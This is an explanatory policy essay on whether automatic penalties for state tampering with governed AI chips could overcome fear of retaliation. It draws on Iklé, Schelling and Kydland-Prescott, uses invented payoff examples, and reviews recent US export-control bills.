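# Automatic penalties for tampering with governed AI chips, and the fear of escalation

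## Governed AI chips, detected tampering and the fear of punishing it

An AI chip is a processor that developers use to train and run AI models, often with thousands in a single data centre. A governed AI chip is subject to rules on its location, use or configuration, and hardware, firmware (the low-level software on the device) or inspections help to check compliance. A rule might keep the chip in a certain country, or out of any cluster above a certain size. Chips attract such rules because so few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and that only three companies produce high-bandwidth memory.

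Anyone who gains from breaking a rule on AI chips has a reason to tamper with them, for example by disabling the location check, feeding it false data or replacing the firmware. States that agreed on such rules would need to detect tampering and respond to it. They might well do nothing, because they expect the violator to retaliate. One proposed remedy is an automatic penalty, set by the parties in advance, that takes effect when a stated condition is met unless someone stops it.

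### Noticing tampering and stopping it

Interference with a tamper-evident chip leaves a sign that an inspector or a remote check can find, such as a broken seal or a cryptographic signature that no longer verifies. A tamper-responding chip erases its keys or disables itself when its sensors detect drilling, probing or an unusual voltage. Neither design makes interference impossible. Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody checks for it, and a tamper response works only if the sensors detect the attack before the attacker finds a way around them.

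The value of this protection depends on who holds the chip. A smuggler has little time and perhaps no laboratory. A state that hosts a data centre controls the chips, the building, the power supply and the police, and its engineers can destroy as many chips as they like while they learn how the sensors work. How long an AI chip would withstand a national laboratory is an open question, and it seems prudent to assume that the protection would eventually fail. Hiding the attempt would be harder, at least where inspectors know how many chips there should be and where, because the state would struggle to explain why several thousand devices had stopped responding or had seals that no longer matched the records.

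Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident than this about prevention. They describe a regime in which every chip sits in a monitored facility, inspectors have continuing physical access, and cameras and measurements of power and network traffic track the workload. If doubt remains, the operator cuts the power to the whole building, which they expect to suffice. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside questions of sovereignty, and cutting the power requires someone on site who is willing to do it. If a host government decided to break the agreement, it could send the inspectors home and leave the power on, and everyone would know but no one present could stop it.

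Punishment becomes a problem only after detection has worked, and detection has limits of its own, mostly for undeclared chips. According to the same paper, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough to run 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers at Epoch AI, whose counts the paper uses, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

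### "After detection, what?"

The classic statement of that problem is *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum by Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Iklé argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

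Iklé sharpened the point in a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, when the agreement under discussion was a ban on nuclear tests. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes the article's central claim that even a very high probability of detection fails to deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". All three responses are possible with chips. A state could discourage a penalty by threatening enough harm that no one imposes it, circumvent a supply cut-off by buying through a third country, or absorb one by relying on its stockpile or its own factories.

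Iklé called a response restorative if it only brings back the military situation from before the agreement. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than that. Under an agreement on AI chips, a restorative response would mean that the injured states drop their own limits and resume whatever building or training they had given up. Iklé thought restorative measures were a poor deterrent, and summed up the cheat's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we’re even". The cheat comes out ahead unless the others notice and manage to respond, and even then it only returns to where it would have been without the agreement.

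A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on that assumption. (The numbers are illustrative and not Iklé's.) Let g be the gain from tampering, d the chance of detection, r the chance that the injured states react once they have detected it, and P the punishment they add on top of taking the gain away. The violator's expected return is then

(1 − dr)g − drP.

With a purely restorative response, the punishment P is zero, and a violator gains on average from cheating unless detection and reaction are both certain. With a punitive response, the violator loses on average once P exceeds g(1 − dr)/(dr), where g is the gain from cheating, d is the chance of detection and r is the chance that a reaction follows. Suppose inspectors catch nine violations in ten. If a reaction is certain to follow, a punishment worth about a ninth of the gain is enough. If the violator puts the chance of a reaction at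 one in ten, the punishment has to be about ten times the gain. Perfect detection would only lower that to nine times, while raising the chance of a reaction to one half, with detection unchanged, would lower it to about 1.2 times.

Even a prompt restorative response to chip tampering may restore little. A state that has trained a model on tampered chips for six months still has the model after the other side resumes its own training.

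To prevent violations through punitive responses, Iklé wrote, states must show "evident determination to make a double sacrifice" by taking on a heavier defence burden and risking a step-up in military competition. He doubted that they would. According to Roberts, he expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and to be hard to sustain because the injured state often values longer-term policies above responding to a single evasion. He had little faith in world opinion because he thought people forget violations too quickly.

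Roberts revisited the article forty years later to see whether its pessimism still held. By then the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures. Many of them had their own bodies for handling complaints, such as the commission in which Washington and Moscow discussed compliance with their 1972 agreements, or the organisation that investigates alleged breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UN Security Council had become the last resort for complaints. Governments had also learned something about when sanctions work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions had been instrumental in moving its leadership.

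Other changes had made punishment harder. It is clear whether a nuclear test has happened, but it is hard to tell permitted defensive work on biological agents from forbidden offensive work. As treaties gained members, more of them had nothing at stake in any given violation.

Roberts thought the outlook depended on whether the major powers had enough of a stake in arms control to cooperate against violators. His pressing cases included Iraq and North Korea, which were far weaker than the powers that confronted them. The main parties to an agreement on AI chips would presumably be the United States and China. Each can seriously harm the other's economy, and each holds a veto in the Security Council. In this respect, the problem looks more like the one Iklé faced in 1961 than like Iraq in the 1990s.

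### What fear of escalation means

Fear of escalation, in the exact sense, is the situation in which a state would punish a violation if the target did not hit back, but holds off because it expects that the target will. Let B be what the punishing state expects to gain from imposing the penalty (mostly future compliance), C what the penalty costs it directly, for instance in lost sales, and H the further harm it expects from counter-retaliation, that is, from measures by the punished state against those that punished it. Fear of escalation is then the case

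C < B < C + H.

The penalty is worth its direct cost, but not the direct cost and a reprisal combined. If the target could not retaliate, H would be zero and the penalty would go ahead.

That last test separates fear from two other reasons for doing nothing, the first of which is doubt about the evidence. A government that is unsure whether tampering took place, or who did it, has reason to hold off even when it doesn't fear the target, because punishing an innocent party teaches nobody to comply. Roberts gives examples of how such doubt builds up. In the 1980s, in the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its allies of waging chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince other governments, and many friendly ones concluded that they could not rely on American handling of evidence. The Clinton administration later seemed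 unable to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons.

The other is indifference, where B is smaller than C even without fear of a reprisal. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. The cheating did not threaten them.

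Better inspections help a government that doubts the evidence of tampering, but not one that already believes the evidence and is afraid to punish the tampering. An automatic penalty might help the frightened government, but it would be dangerous where the evidence is poor.

Outsiders often struggle to tell which reason applies. Governments seldom announce that they are afraid, and one that fears Chinese retaliation can always ask for another inspection instead. Roberts remarks that other governments must find it more convenient to argue with Washington about the evidence than to join punitive measures.

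There is some basis for expecting a reprisal in this field, because China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports and has done so before. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion piece by advocates of cutting US defence dependence on China, recalls that China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. In 2025 it banned exports of many critical minerals and used export controls to cut off rare earth sales to the US defence industry. Neither episode shows that Washington dropped a penalty for fear of reprisal.

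Beijing's displeasure does not always stop American action either. In July 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned a reported Senate plan to add three export-control bills to its annual defence bill, and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The embassy named no countermeasure in the remarks Chow quotes, and Congress carried on with the bills.

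### The position in December 2026

International agreements on AI chips exist only as proposals, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them. They divide any such agreement into the rules, the institutions that enforce the rules and penalize violations, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. Their taxonomy covers the mechanisms but leaves out the institutions, which are the subject of Iklé's question.

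National export controls do exist, and those of the United States are about to change. In early December, Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard*, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include three bills in the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The Match Act would tighten limits on the machines that make chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or check the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. When Eastland reported this, negotiators had not yet released the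 final text and Congress had yet to pass it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to a rule about tampering. Its June 2026 wording appears in an amendment filed in the House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), and the final law may differ. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The term is broad enough to include periodic on-site audits, attestations by an American company, or a signal by which the chip confirms its location to a trusted server. The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch.

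Its provisions on what happens after tampering is discovered are limited. The Commerce rule "may include" a duty to report cases in which the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or in which there is evidence of tampering. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes an earlier version, passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March, that made this duty compulsory. Under Huizenga's text, a breach of the section automatically counts as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the Secretary can use that Act's penalty powers. But the section prescribes no particular penalty for tampering and sets no deadline for officials to decide on one. The Secretary may also waive the requirements, on stated grounds of competitiveness and national security and with 30 days' notice to Congress. The duties fall on exporters, sellers and others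 who handle the chips, and the section provides no measure against a foreign state that tampers with them.

Industry practice has the same gap. Nvidia announced around the beginning of December that cloud providers outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for failing to comply. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to go further with a bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

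For now, officials who learn of a violation decide whether to penalise it. This can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce added the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms, on 23 November 2026, after weeks of news coverage of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. Nobody in Lau and colleagues' account attributes the delay to fear of what China might do.

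## What makes a penalty automatic

A penalty is more automatic when fewer steps depend on someone being willing to act. The Megaspeed case had several such steps before Commerce listed the company, and somebody could have stalled it at any of them.

Under an agreement on AI chips, the penalty process would have six steps: a signal that something is wrong, a finding of fact, attribution of the violation to a state, a trigger for the penalty, its execution, and relief from it.

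### Six places to stop a penalty

The signal of tampering might be a broken seal, a failed location check or a chip that no longer responds. A host state can suppress it by barring the inspectors, which everyone will notice, or by reporting a batch of faulty hardware, which has almost no consequences the first time. The inspectorate can also delay or withhold a report.

Inspectors or a council of member states then establish what happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists five responses to ambiguous evidence, in order of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a pause of the suspect's computing clusters, and a partial penalty. This sequence is sensible, but a government afraid of escalation could spend months on the milder responses and look responsible throughout.

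Attribution is a separate job, because knowing that somebody broke the seals does not establish who is responsible. In Syria, the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, splits the work between two teams. Its Fact-Finding Mission determines whether toxic chemicals were used as weapons, but its mandate excludes naming the culprit. A separate Investigation and Identification Team looks for the perpetrators. States can block attribution by leaving no team to do it. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the previous attribution team collapsed in 2017, and the OPCW did not vote to create a new one until June 2018. In between, the Mission could confirm a chemical attack but could not say who was behind it.

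A complaint by a member state, a determination by a president, or the lapse of a licence that nobody has renewed may trigger the penalty. When a person has to trigger it, the easiest way to stop the penalty is to do nothing, because the question then never comes up and nobody has to defend a decision.

Licensing officers carry out the penalty by refusing permits, and customs officers by holding shipments. A government that openly refuses to take part breaks its obligations, but one that enforces them loosely faces few consequences unless someone is monitoring its trade. Governments can also lift a penalty after it takes effect or waive it beforehand. The target has strong reason to press for either, and a government that gives in can present the concession as diplomacy.

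A penalty is more automatic when fewer of the steps up to its execution need a willing official. A step needs one if the penalty stops when all the officials involved do nothing. If the penalty would go ahead anyway, somebody has to act to stop it and take responsibility for doing so. This difference matters for fear of escalation because frightened governments mostly do nothing. At the relief step, by contrast, requiring members to vote to lift the penalty keeps it in place if they do nothing, whereas a penalty that expires after ninety days unless they renew it would end.

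### Four forms of penalty

Proposals for AI agreements often mix automatic penalties with ones that someone must decide to impose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists three enforcement options in a single sentence: revoking offline licences, having chips deactivate themselves under a cap on computation, and restricting trade. A chip can shut down at a cap without anyone's consent at that moment, but someone has to revoke a licence, and governments have to restrict trade. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing built into firmware. If an official has to press the kill switch, the penalty is discretionary, even if the chips shut down immediately afterwards.

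Officials who learn of a violation can choose whether to impose a discretionary penalty, but they must impose a mandatory one after an official finding that the violation occurred. Under the U.S. Code section *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, for example, the president "shall forthwith impose" a list of sanctions once he determines that a country has made certain nuclear transfers.

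A default penalty takes effect after a complaint unless a vote stops it. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran is the best-known case. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact on the veto?*, report that some Security Council diplomats called it "reversing the power of the veto", because a single permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing a resolution to keep them off. They also report that some of the Council's sanctions committees have occasionally used a similar rule, "negative consensus", under which a decision passes unless the members agree to reject it.

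A machine-executed penalty is one that the device itself inflicts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Their report covers verification and leaves enforcement aside, but this enclosure serves both purposes.

| Form | Who decides | Who can halt it | How fast it acts |
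|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | Governments, once they know of the violation | Any government whose consent is needed, by doing nothing | No limit; it can take months or never happen |
| Mandatory | The official or body that makes the finding | The same official or body, by making no finding; anyone with a waiver | Soon after the finding, which may itself have no deadline |
| Default | The party that complains | Possible complainants, by staying silent; after a complaint, a vote | After a fixed period, 30 days in the case of snapback |
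| Machine-executed | The parties, when they agree on the chip's design | Anyone who can defeat the sensors or who controls the licences | Almost at once for a tamper response; by the next renewal for a licence |

### 400 broken seals

A hypothetical case shows where discretion lies under each form of automatic penalty. Inspectors visit a data centre with 20,000 governed AI chips and find broken seals on 400 of them. The host state owns most of the company that runs the site. It says that a maintenance contractor opened the units without permission and has since lost the contract. The agreed penalty for tampering by a state is a six-month halt to shipments of new AI chips.

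The contractor story is a good defence. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the standard articles on state responsibility, does not attribute private conduct to a state as a rule, but does if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, writing about cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three independent tests. A majority shareholding does not by itself meet any of them. The inspectors would need evidence of something like an order, which they are unlikely to find with the chips.

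Under a discretionary rule, the case might proceed as it would under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its Executive Council acts within hours or days, in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling before they take protective action of their own. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. So within a week the Council might rule against the host state and call for a halt to shipments. The penalty might still not follow, because each supplying government would decide for itself whether to stop selling, and each could cite the contractor as a reason not to.

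A mandatory rule would require the suppliers to stop supplying the state once the council finds that the state tampered with the chips. The suppliers would lose their excuse for continuing, and the pressure would move to the council, whose members know what their finding will trigger. The council could still make a political choice through the wording of its resolution, by agreeing that tampering took place but leaving open who was behind it, so that the rule would not apply.

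Treaty drafters could narrow that gap by changing what counts as the state's act. The U.S. Code section attributes certain illegal exports to a country when the exporter acts "on behalf of or in the interests of" it. This standard is looser than the International Law Commission's tests, and it might well cover a contractor who tampered to give a state-owned company more computing power. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations. A cloud provider or host government can be expected to notice a violation on its own premises or territory before a foreign inspector does, so a failure to report could count as a sign of complicity. In the invented case, the state mentioned the contractor only after the inspectors had found the seals, which would count against it. It is easier to establish when a state reported a violation than whether it secretly ordered one, but a duty to report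 would sometimes punish a state that really had missed the breach.

With a default penalty, any member can complain, and shipments stop after 30 days unless the council votes to continue them. If the complainant can veto that vote, nobody has to prove that the contractor story is false, and the council's other members cannot protect the host state by stalling. But a member still has to file the complaint, and that member becomes the obvious target for retaliation. Every member that wants the violation punished would therefore prefer that another member file it.

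In the machine-executed version, sensors disable the 400 chips when somebody opens their enclosures, perhaps weeks before the inspectors arrive. Nobody has to establish who opened them, because the penalty falls on the chips either way. The penalty is also small. At $30,000 per Nvidia H100, the figure Baker and colleagues use for a rough estimate of replacement costs, replacing the 400 chips would cost $12 million, and the other 19,600 keep running. In Iklé's terms, this removes most of the gain from cheating but adds very little punishment. Punishing the state would mean withholding operating licences from the rest of the site, and somebody would then have to decide whether the contractor was acting for the state after all. Somebody also has to decide whether to sell the state 400 replacements.

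Whether a penalty is automatic depends largely on whether officials must sign to shut a site down or to keep it running. Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcement might require approval from several parties, to guard against abuse. Requiring all of them to approve a shutdown makes the penalty harder to impose, because each added official must also be willing to act. If they must all approve each licence renewal instead, any one of them can shut the site down by not signing, much as one permanent member of the UN Security Council could restore the sanctions on Iran. They also describe a weaker arrangement in which designated chips belonging to the host state grant the licences and the foreign inspectorate only observes. This would help to reveal undeclared data centres but would give the inspectorate no power to punish.

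### A waiver, a silent complainant and an unapplied sanction

Some real rules, such as the US Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008, are hard to classify. The act bars arms sales and military aid to governments on an annual list of those complicit in recruiting or using child soldiers, unless the president waives the ban in the national interest. Once a government is listed, the penalty follows if officials do nothing, so the rule looks fairly automatic by the test above. But presidents waived the ban on more than $7 billion in sales and aid over 14 years, about 97 per cent of what the law would have blocked, according to the Stimson Center's *Data and Trends*. In February 2026 the US Department of State waived it again, in full for Ethiopia and in part for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (*Determination and Certification With Respect to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, 2026).

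That 97 per cent is a share of money, so a few large recipients could account for most of it, and some governments may still have changed their conduct to get off the list. Even so, a ban that presidents lift so routinely is close to discretionary. The definition therefore has to include how hard a penalty is to stop, as well as how many willing officials it needs. A waiver that takes one signature is easy to issue. The U.S. Code section makes a waiver harder after a nuclear detonation, when the president can waive the sanctions only if Congress first passes a joint resolution to allow it.

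The child-soldiers law also shows that a mandatory penalty can be delayed when officials are late in making the finding that triggers it. The 2025 list was due by 30 June of that year but came out on 19 February 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker*. A deadline for the finding does little to prevent such delays if missing it has no consequence.

Snapback is hard to classify for a different reason. This kind of penalty is automatic only once a state complains, and no state had a duty to do so. Letters summarised in a UN Security Council document (2025) show that France, Germany and the United Kingdom activated the Iran deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and notified the Council of "significant non-performance" on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* recounts.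 The automatic part therefore took a month, but for more than five and a half years before that, the three governments could have started it and, for whatever reasons, did not. Even the right to start it was open to dispute. In a UN Security Council document (2020), the United States claimed a "fixed right" to invoke snapback although it had already left the deal.

The return of those sanctions raises another difficulty, because states can decline to apply a penalty that is legally in force. According to Citizen Portal's *U.N. briefing*, a summary of a Security Council meeting, several member states rejected the validity and effect of the snapback. Their statements do not prove that they violated the sanctions, but a government that considers a sanction void has little reason to tell its customs officers to enforce it. A halt to chip shipments would have the same weakness if a major supplier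 or a transit country disputed the complaint.

### Adoption, execution and irrevocability

"Automatic" covers three separate properties. Adoption is automatic if the penalty becomes binding without a new decision to impose it. Execution is automatic if the harm follows without anyone's further cooperation. A penalty is irrevocable if nobody can lift it or undo its effects, though in practice irrevocability is a matter of degree.

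Snapback sanctions were adopted automatically once a complaint was in, but governments around the world had to carry them out. The Security Council can still lift the sanctions, but any permanent member can veto the resolution. A kill switch controlled by an official executes automatically, but the official must decide to use it, and the shutdown can be reversed. When an operating licence lapses because a chip fails its checks, the penalty is adopted and executed automatically, but a new signature reverses it. An enclosure that destroys its chip adopts and executes the penalty automatically and irreversibly, but only for that one chip.

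The parties to an agreement can choose among these properties. For instance, they could make a halt to shipments binding by default but easy to lift, so that supplies resume within days if the contractor story is true.

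## Why giving up the choice to punish might deter

An easily lifted halt to chip shipments protects a state that turns out to be innocent, but it also gives a guilty state a reason to retaliate, because retaliation might get the halt lifted. The main argument for automatic penalties is that they remove this reason. If nobody can call the penalty off, retaliating leaves the punished state worse off. A state that fears retaliation could then commit in advance to punishing tampering, and potential violators would believe it.

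### The traffic ticket and the time lock

The argument goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will choose, to bargaining and nuclear strategy. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

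His simplest example is the sale of a house. The seller knows that the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so she doesn't believe him when he says he will stop at $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

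Some threats are credible without a device that binds the state to carry them out. An attacker expects its victim to fight back, because the victim would want to anyway. In the 1950s, however, the United States threatened massive nuclear retaliation against minor aggression, which would have badly hurt both sides. A state that makes such a threat does not want to carry it out, and its opponent knows this. The state still has a reason to bind itself to do so, because if the threat works it will never have to.

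Schelling explains in a footnote how binding oneself defeats a counter-threat. Police officers carried numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer let him off, so the driver had nothing to gain by threatening the officer. A time lock on a bank vault has the same effect, since robbers gain nothing by threatening a clerk who cannot open it. An automatic penalty for chip tampering would likewise leave governments unable to withhold the punishment, so threatening them would achieve nothing.

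An automatic penalty would also change who has what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the harm. The potential violator would have it, before tampering, rather than the punishing state, which has it after the tampering when the penalty is discretionary.

Schelling later added other ways for a state to tie its hands, notably in *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Introduction* (Reiter 2025), which opens a book that disputes much of this tradition, groups them under five headings: running a shared risk of accidental war, signing alliance treaties, stationing small "tripwire" forces abroad, appearing mad, and making the response automatic.

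An automatic penalty for chip tampering will work as the argument predicts only if the punishing states can really give up the choice to punish and the potential violator knows they have done so. The potential violator must also be a state that retaliates only to change a decision.

### Why the best plan changes

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan beforehand is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed how this undermines economic policy. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people expect that once the houses are standing, the government will think it best to protect them, so they build. They would build elsewhere if they were sure that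 the defences would never come. The committee that awarded the two economists the Nobel Prize describes the same problem with tax rates and monetary policy (Nobel Prize, 2004).

This problem can arise even when the government is neither weak nor dishonest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it arises even in a society of identical households. That was a surprise, since one would expect complaints about government under a greedy despot or among citizens with conflicting goals. Replacing timid officials with braver ones might therefore do little to help enforce chip rules, because letting a violation pass can be the sensible decision at the time.

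A state's threat to punish tampering is valuable beforehand because it may prevent the tampering. Once tampering has happened, the state weighs the harm it would suffer from imposing the penalty against what the penalty can still achieve. Punishing one violator may discourage the next, but whether that is reason enough to punish depends largely on the reprisal the state expects.

### A worked example

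The numbers in this example are invented. Tampering is worth 10 to the violator, and inspectors detect it 80 per cent of the time. If the punisher imposes the penalty, the violator loses 30 and the punisher loses 5. Punishing is worth 8 to the punisher, mainly because it improves future compliance. If the violator retaliates, the punisher loses another 20 and the violator another 5.

With these figures, fear of escalation holds the punisher back. Without a reprisal, it would gain 3 by punishing, so there would be no time inconsistency and no need for an automatic rule. With a reprisal, it would lose 17, so a punisher with discretion does nothing and the violator keeps its 10.

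The violator's threat to retaliate has to be credible too. Once a penalty is in force, the violator loses another 5 by retaliating, so it needs a reason to do so. A discretionary penalty gives it one, because the officials who imposed the penalty can lift it, and losing 20 to a reprisal might well persuade them to.

If the penalty is irrevocable, a violator would lose 5 by retaliating and gain nothing, so one that cares only about these gains and losses does not retaliate. Tampering gains it 10 but carries an 80 per cent chance of losing 30, for an expected payoff of 10 − 24 = −14. It therefore does not tamper, the penalty is never imposed, and neither side loses anything.

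Few real penalties are quite irrevocable. Let q be the chance that retaliation gets the penalty lifted before it bites. Retaliation then saves the violator 30q on average and costs it 5, so it pays once q exceeds 1/6. A violator that plans to retaliate expects detection to cost it 5 for the reprisal plus 30(1 − q) for the penalty, and the expected value of tampering is

10 − 0.8 × [5 + 30(1 − q)] = 24q − 18.

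This is above zero, and tampering pays again, once q exceeds 3/4.

| Penalty | Would the violator retaliate? | Expected value of tampering to the violator | Punisher's result after a detected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | Yes, so the punisher never imposes the penalty | 10 | 0 |
| Irrevocable (q = 0) | No | −14 | 3 |
| Lifted half the time after retaliation (q = 1/2) | Yes | −6 | −18.5 |
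| Lifted nine times in ten (q = 9/10) | Yes | 3.6 | −19.7 |

When q is between 1/6 and 3/4, the rule still deters, but any violation that inspectors detect brings retaliation. A state might tamper anyway because it misjudged the odds or because one of its agencies acted alone. At q = 1/2, the punisher would then lose 18.5 on average, whereas a punisher with discretion would not have punished the violation. If each act of tampering also harms the punisher by 10 (another invented figure), a rule with q = 1/2 is better than doing nothing only if it prevents at least six in ten of the violations that would otherwise occur.

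A heavier penalty widens the range of q in which a violator is deterred from tampering but would retaliate if penalized. If the violator loses 60 from the penalty and the other figures stay the same, retaliation is worthwhile once q exceeds 1/12, and tampering is worthwhile only once q exceeds 7/8. The heavier penalty deters more violators and gives those that tamper anyway more reason to retaliate.

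A fast penalty reduces the incentive to retaliate because it soon leaves little harm to avoid. A violator that gets a six-month halt to shipments lifted in the first week avoids almost all of the harm. But once a penalty has inflicted 25 of its 30 units of harm, even a reprisal that was certain to end it would spare the violator only the last 5 units, which is no more than it would lose by retaliating.

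### Tying hands and sinking costs

Unlike the buyer and seller in Schelling's story, governments seldom know each other's valuations, so a state may bind itself partly to show others how much it cares. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways of doing this. Leaders tie their hands when they act so that they will be penalised, usually by their own voters, only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they take an expensive step at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and cannot recover the expense whatever happens next.

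In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either signal, tying hands or sinking costs. On average they do better by tying their hands, although the risk of war, assessed in advance, is higher than with sinking costs. A leader who ties their hands incurs no costs if the other side gives way, but is stuck if it stands firm. Fearon, in a passage Reiter quotes, wrote that tying hands tends to "lock in" the leader.

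An automatic penalty is a way of tying hands. A state could instead sink costs by spending heavily on inspectors and laboratories to show that it takes tampering seriously. Slantchev's *Military Threats* explains that such spending has limited effect because the money is gone whether or not the state acts on its threat, so it doesn't change what the state gains or loses by punishing. The spending can reveal that a state was already determined to punish, but it can't make the state determined. In the worked example, a punisher that had spent heavily on inspectors would still lose 17 by punishing.

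Some spending does change the later decision. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning a war. A dissertation, *Signaling or Safeguarding*, argues that such signals can be better than purely tied hands, since the investment also hedges against deterrence failing.

The nearest equivalent for chips is probably a stockpile of critical minerals, or a second supplier of them, which costs money beforehand but makes a reprisal less painful. If the punisher in the example could reduce the harm of a reprisal from 20 to less than 3, it would choose to punish without an automatic rule. If it could reduce the harm only to 10, it still wouldn't choose to punish, because it would lose 7. But it would lose less if it had an automatic rule and somebody broke it, so the stockpile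 is worth having either way.

### Whether a state can bind itself

Schelling himself cautioned that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments, and that most of the ways they try are ambiguous or uncertain. The house buyer can rely on a court to enforce his bet, but a government can repeal a law it has passed and can usually withdraw from a treaty it has signed. Schelling's example of a government binding itself is that American negotiators have a firm position when the law limits what they may concede and Congress will clearly not reconvene in time to change it. This suggests that a commitment need not be permanent. If repealing an automatic penalty takes a year and the confrontation over a violation lasts three months, the commitment may hold long enough.

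The seller can undo even the buyer's bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Schelling concluded that a contractual commitment mostly moves the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or persuade. The target of an automatic chip penalty would likewise pressure whoever could waive it.

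He suggested that the buyer either bet with so many people that the seller cannot practically negotiate with them all, or deal with a firm whose whole business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. An agreement on chips could copy the first remedy by requiring many states to consent before the penalty ends, and the second by giving the decision to an inspectorate that would lose its purpose if it gave in. Each would lower q, but not to zero, since a determined state can threaten several governments at once and a frightened government can stop funding the inspectorate.

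Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, both the threatener and the target have an interest in undoing it. In the worked example, if a penalty is followed by a reprisal, the violator loses 35 and the punisher loses 17. A face-saving reinterpretation of the rule would spare both sides these losses, so both would press for a way out.

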